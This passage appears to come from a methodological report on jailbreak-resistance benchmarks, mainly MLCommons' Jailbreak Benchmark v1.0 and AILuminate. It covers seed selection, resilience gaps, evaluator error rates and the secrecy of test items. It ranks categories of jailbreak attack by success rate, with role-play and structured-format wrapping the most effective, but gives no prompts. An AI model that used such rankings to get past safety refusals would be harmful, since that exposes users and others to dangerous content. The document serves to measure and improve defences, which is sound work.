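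Running the full loop for jailbreak evaluators would take a lot of skilled work. In the second round of *Adversarial NLI*, writers spent an average of about six minutes on each verified error, or roughly 100 hours per 1,000 errors, not counting the time spent checking them. Long responses about weapons or fraud would take longer, and checking them may require experts. The writers would also need to look for harmless responses that the evaluator wrongly flags. Otherwise, retraining could raise its false-positive rate, as it did for Dinan and colleagues.

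## Private test sets released in versions

The owner of a test can also keep its items secret, run the models itself and publish only the results. Every model is then tested on the same items, developers can't train on them, and the owner can replace them in a later version. MLCommons, a non-profit association that builds AI benchmarks with companies and universities, has begun testing jailbreak resistance this way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, describes its first complete run. The attacks seemed to expose weaknesses that plain requests did not, but the evaluator made so many mistakes in validation that the size of those weaknesses is uncertain.

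### AILuminate's practice and official sets

The jailbreak benchmark builds on AILuminate, a test of plain harmful requests (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). AILuminate covers 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and hate. For each language, MLCommons has about 12,000 practice prompts, which developers can use to improve their models, and 12,000 hidden official prompts, which determine the published grades. Anyone can download a smaller demo set, but developers have to ask MLCommons for the full practice set. The models graded at the launch had no advance access to the prompts or the evaluator, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

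According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers produced more than twice as many prompts as the benchmark needed, and MLCommons split them into the two sets. If the split was random, the sets can reveal overfitting much as Kaggle's public and private scores do. For example, if a model gives unsafe responses to 2% of prompts and each set has 12,000 independent prompts, chance would rarely make its two scores differ by more than 0.35 percentage points. If the model did one percentage point better on the practice set, its developer had probably trained or tuned it on those prompts.

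### How the jailbreak benchmark works

The jailbreak benchmark sends each of 264 seed requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, to the target model in plain form and again in disguised forms. The resilience gap is the rate of unsafe responses to the disguised requests minus the rate for the plain ones. The benchmark leaves out AILuminate's twelfth category, specialised advice, because its rule only requires a disclaimer, which someone using a jailbreak would ignore.

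To choose the seeds, MLCommons ran the practice prompts on 12 models and kept the prompts that drew at least two responses the evaluator judged unsafe. It ranked these by how many models had responded safely, and two people picked 24 of the top 75 for each hazard. Most models handle the selected prompts safely, which leaves room for an attack to increase the number of unsafe responses. But some seeds may have qualified only because the evaluator wrongly flagged two responses, a risk that Jailbreak Distillation shares.

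The disguised versions are secret, but the seeds come from the practice set, so developers may have trained on them. This could lower the unsafe rate on plain requests and widen the gap. In version 1.1, MLCommons plans to take the seeds from the official set instead.

The benchmark uses 12 published attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories in version 0.7 of a taxonomy that MLCommons (2026) released in February. For each attack, researchers tried several configurations on about 15 other prompts and three models, then kept the most successful one. They left one attack out of the analysis because the evaluator could not judge its results properly, so the figures cover 11 attacks.

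All eight target models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. MLCommons selected the most downloaded models from one hosting service's catalogue, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. It originally selected ten, but two became unavailable when the service changed its offering.

### Results by hazard, attack and model

Across all eight models, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 points.

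| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 points |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 points |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 points |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 points |
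| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Violent crimes had the best score on plain requests, with 98.4% of responses judged safe, but also the largest gap. The unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so someone who saw only the plain score would have thought this hazard almost solved. The 1.56% is three responses out of 192, which means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.5%. The range could be wider because all eight models got the same 24 requests, but sampling error cannot explain a rise to 16.67%.

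The paper suggests that models refuse these requests most reliably when they are stated plainly, so an attack has the most refusals to bypass. Unsafe rates differ less between hazards under attack, spanning 8 points compared with 19 on plain requests.

The type of attack mattered more than the hazard. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct override and small changes to the text did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, barely above the rate for plain requests. The overall gap between attacks and plain requests therefore depends on the mix of attacks, whereas a real attacker would try the ones that work best. If MLCommons added another 11 attacks with a 12% success rate, the average would fall from 18.65% to about 15.3% and the gap would shrink from 7.6 points to 4.2,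 although no model had become safer.

The average also hides a difference between small and large models. The three small models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five large ones must have averaged roughly zero. The paper calls this difference preliminary because there are so few models. One of the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, helped to generate one attack and choose the configurations of the others, which may have inflated its gap. The boundary between the classes is 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 31B, classed as large, had a negative gap. Counting it as small would lower the small models' average to below 16 points.

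### Error rates that cannot fit the results

The evaluator is a group of language models that checks for refusals and decodes disguised text if necessary. It gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it legitimises the harmful act and one for how far it enables it. For most hazards, a 2 on either score makes the response unsafe. On human-labelled responses, the evaluator missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. MLCommons had chosen a configuration that misses few unsafe responses but wrongly flags more safe ones.

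An evaluator with these error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if all of them were safe. Yet on the benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of responses to attacks. The standard correction for evaluator errors, derived earlier, gives:

(0.1865 − 0.379) ÷ (0.836 − 0.379) = −0.42

The published figures imply a true unsafe rate of −42%, which is impossible, so the published error rates cannot both hold for the responses the benchmark counted. The paper does not report this calculation.

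The labelled responses probably differed from the rest. They came from 15 seed requests, ten attacks and 12 models, while the benchmark used 264 seeds, 11 attacks and eight models. The labelled set did not include two of the benchmark's original 12 attacks. The paper also found that the labels varied more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who labelled it.

One possibility is that the labelled set had fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose the evaluator never flags a plain refusal, wrongly flags 37.9% of other safe responses, and still catches 83.6% of unsafe ones. The true unsafe rate under attack would then depend heavily on how many of the safe responses were refusals:

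| Safe responses that are plain refusals | Overall false-positive rate | Estimated true unsafe rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15.2% | 5% |
| 70% | 11.4% | 10% |
| 80% | 7.6% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% | 22% |

The resilience gap is just as uncertain. If the evaluator's error rates were the same with and without attacks, the true gap would be 9 to 10 points rather than the measured 7.57. But the paper acknowledges that responses to attacks are harder to judge. If the true unsafe rate was 5% in both conditions and recall was 83.6%, a rise in the false-positive rate from 7.3% to 15.2% would produce the whole gap. False positives on 15% of the attacked responses could also account for most of the rise in the result for violent crimes.

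That extreme is unlikely, since many other studies have found that these kinds of jailbreaks work. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much of the rise is real, but people could find out by labelling a random sample of the benchmark's own responses. With 1,000 independent responses and a true unsafe rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points.

MLCommons relies on relative grades to reduce the effect of evaluator errors. It divides each model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model, the second-best small model on plain requests. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns a grade of "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". If the evaluator misses the same share of harm in every model, the misses cancel out in the ratio. But false positives push the ratios towards 1, because they add a similar amount to every model's rate. If the reference model has a true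 unsafe rate of 2% and another model has 8%, the true ratio of 4 should earn a "Poor". An evaluator with 83.6% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would measure 11.5% and 15.9%, a ratio of 1.4, which earns a "Good".

The top grade, "Excellent", requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. A model that never gave an unsafe response would still miss that grade if the evaluator wrongly flagged more than one response in 1,000.

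### Models that looked safer under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative resilience gaps, meaning the evaluator flagged a smaller share of their responses under attack than on plain requests. The paper gives several possible explanations, with very different implications for safety.

The model may have recognised the jailbreak and refused. That protects users from known attacks, but the model might also refuse a harmless request in the same format. Or it may have failed to understand the disguised request and written something irrelevant. A more capable successor could then be easier to attack, since encoding attacks, for example, only work on models that can decode them. The evaluator may also have failed to decode a harmful response and passed it as safe. Genuine robustness could keep a gap close to zero, but a clearly negative gap needs another cause, such as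 the model becoming more cautious when it detects an attack.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by putting harmless requests through the same attacks. A model that answers them correctly has understood the format, and one that refuses them is reacting to the disguise. People would also need to read a sample of the responses that the evaluator passed. MLCommons is considering separate tests for refusals triggered by the jailbreak and refusals triggered by the harmful request.

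Sexual content had a negative gap across all models combined. It also had the highest unsafe rate on plain requests, so attacks had fewer refusals to overcome. A disguise that confused a model could therefore easily prevent more harmful answers than it produced.

### Why 7.57 is not an improvement on 19.8

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reported a resilience gap of 19.8 points for version 0.5 of the benchmark. The gap fell to 7.57 in a year, but nearly every part of the test had changed, so the fall may not reflect rapid progress.

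| | Version 0.5 (October 2025) | Version 1.0 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Text models | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Seed requests | 1,200 from the demo set | 264 chosen from the practice set |
| Hazards | 12 | 11 |
| Evaluator | One model with instructions | Group of models in stages |
| Unsafe responses missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Unsafe rate, plain requests | 20.1% | 11.1% |
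| Unsafe rate, under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |

The choice of seeds can greatly affect the results. Models gave unsafe responses to 24.8% of the plain requests about violent crimes in version 0.5 and to 1.56% in version 1.0. MLCommons had chosen the new seeds because most models answered them safely, though better models may also account for some of the fall.

In version 0.5, none of the 39 text models scored better under attack than on plain requests. In version 1.0, three of eight did, all of them large. The small models' average gap of 21 points is close to the version 0.5 figure, so the paper suggests that the new selection of large models accounts for much of the drop in the overall gap. The two versions used different seeds, attacks and evaluators, so even that similarity could be a coincidence.

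The evaluators' error rates aren't comparable either. MLCommons had promised a lower error rate for version 1.0, but the false-positive rate rose. The new evaluator may not be worse, because MLCommons measured the two rates on different labelled responses. In version 0.5, the evaluator flagged only 20.1% of responses to plain requests, although its measured false-positive rate was 29.7%. MLCommons had measured that rate on responses to attacks, which may explain the difference.

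### Putting two versions on one scale

The simplest way to link two versions is to run some of the old models on the new test. Suppose an old model has a gap of 20 points on version 0.5 and 12 on version 1.0. The new test is then 8 points milder for that model. If its successor has a gap of 7 on version 1.0, the successor has improved by 5 points, not the 13 found by comparing its score with the old model's score on version 0.5. Running several old models is better than running one, because a new set of attacks may exploit one model's weaknesses but not another's.

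Open-weight models are well suited to comparing results across benchmark versions, since anyone can keep a copy after a hosting service drops them. But MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists results without the models' names, so outsiders can't match those results to later ones. MLCommons could still make the comparison itself. It could also run the new evaluator on the saved responses from version 0.5, which would show how much of the change in results came from the evaluator, without rerunning the tested models.

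Researchers can also keep some hidden items, called anchors, in both versions. If developers have not learned to block the anchors, any change in the unsafe rate on them reflects a change in the models. Researchers would need about 900 independent responses to anchors from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15%. With 264 seeds and 11 attacks, a full set has up to 2,904 attack prompts, so about a third of them would be enough, or more if responses to prompts from the same seed are correlated.

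Item response theory can then use the anchors to compare models that took different versions. In the Rasch model introduced earlier, the ratio between two models' odds of a safe response is the same at every level of difficulty. Suppose an old model responds safely to 80% of the anchors and a new one to 90%. Their odds are 4 and 9, so the new model's are 2.25 times as high. If the new model scores 70% on the fresh items, its odds there are 2.33, and the old model's would be 2.33 ÷ 2.25, or about 1.04, which corresponds to a score of 51%. The old model's 80% on the old test looked better than the new model's 70% on the new one, but the new model is safer. (The scores are invented, and the calculation assumes that items within each group are equally difficult.)

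This only works if one number can describe a model's resistance to every attack. Goel and colleagues found that models differed widely in their responses to individual tactics, so a single scale could mislead. A separate scale for each category of attack would fit better but would need more anchors. Anchors also become less reliable as companies patch their models against well-known attacks. New models then resist those attacks more easily than old ones do, so the link between versions exaggerates progress. Comparing the old models' results on retired and new attacks would help reveal this.

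### How long private tests last

Secrecy keeps prompts out of training data and, just as importantly, keeps the evaluator away from developers. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer with AILuminate's evaluator could use it to filter a model's responses and get a perfect score, whatever mistakes the evaluator makes. The filtered model would still produce the harmful responses that the evaluator misses.

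They also present BenchRisk, a method for scoring how reliable a benchmark is as a basis for decisions. It lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 measures against them. Reviewers estimate how much each measure reduces the likelihood or severity of a failure. For example, letting developers run a test without limit has a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1. Restricting the runs cuts the likelihood to 0.3, so the risk, which is severity times likelihood, falls from 0.8 to 0.24.

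On BenchRisk's longevity scale of 0 to 100, AILuminate scored 75 and the private version of the ARC-AGI puzzles scored 52. None of the other 24 benchmarks scored more than 28, and the public Anthropic Red Team set scored 5.

These scores are estimates of risk, not measured lifespans. BenchRisk gives points for secrecy, so private benchmarks were bound to do well. BenchRisk also grew out of MLCommons' own work, and some of its researchers helped build AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI set, but they consider seven benchmarks far too few to draw a conclusion. The leaderboard survey discussed earlier had only four private benchmarks and couldn't settle the question either.

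ARC-AGI may be an example of the overfitting to hidden items described earlier. Competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations against its private set over four years, enough for its creators to suspect overfitting. MLCommons therefore also needs to limit how often developers can submit models and how much detail it reports. A new version removes the advantage gained from overfitting, provided the new items don't share the old ones' quirks.

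### What outsiders can check

MLCommons publishes the scoring rules, the evaluator's error rates and the results for each hazard, attack category and model. It withholds the attack prompts and code, the names of the attacks, and the evaluator's component models, instructions and thresholds. One reason is that a list of effective attacks would help people attack open-weight models, which no company can patch once others have downloaded them.

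It also withholds each model's results on individual hazards, but for a different reason. MLCommons decided to publish results this sensitive only with margins of error. Its evaluator answers only yes or no, so a margin could account for sampling error but not for the evaluator's mistakes. Child-safety experts had advised that results for individual models would be useful to organisations fighting child sexual exploitation, but those results won't be available until there is a better evaluator.

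Secrecy also affects which models the benchmark can include. MLCommons left out closed models partly because it would have had to send the secret prompts to their developers' servers, so the benchmark doesn't cover the most capable commercial models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also keeps its items private but does report on closed models. In November 2026 it put the chance that a jailbreak attempt on chemical weapons would succeed at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Testing closed models carries the risk that their developers will keep the prompts, unless they have agreed not to.

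As with companies' own private tests, the main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't rerun the test. Chao and colleagues criticised earlier jailbreak studies for withholding prompts, which made their results impossible to reproduce. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) made a similar complaint in *HELM Safety* about outside evaluators who test models for AI companies before release, because other researchers cannot corroborate their findings.

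As a compromise, MLCommons makes detailed evidence available to authorised auditors and trusted researchers under controlled conditions. By the time of the release, one of its member organisations had reviewed the attack code under this arrangement. Such a review can find faulty attacks, but it doesn't test the evaluator's verdicts, and the published figures on those verdicts conflict.

An auditor could resolve that conflict without releasing any attack prompts. MLCommons could let independent reviewers label a random sample of responses from every model, with and without attacks, and publish only the error rates for each group. It could also publish a hash of each secret file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that a later auditor could confirm that the same items produced the published scores. Goel and colleagues already list a registry of hashes among the records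 that users of the benchmark should keep.
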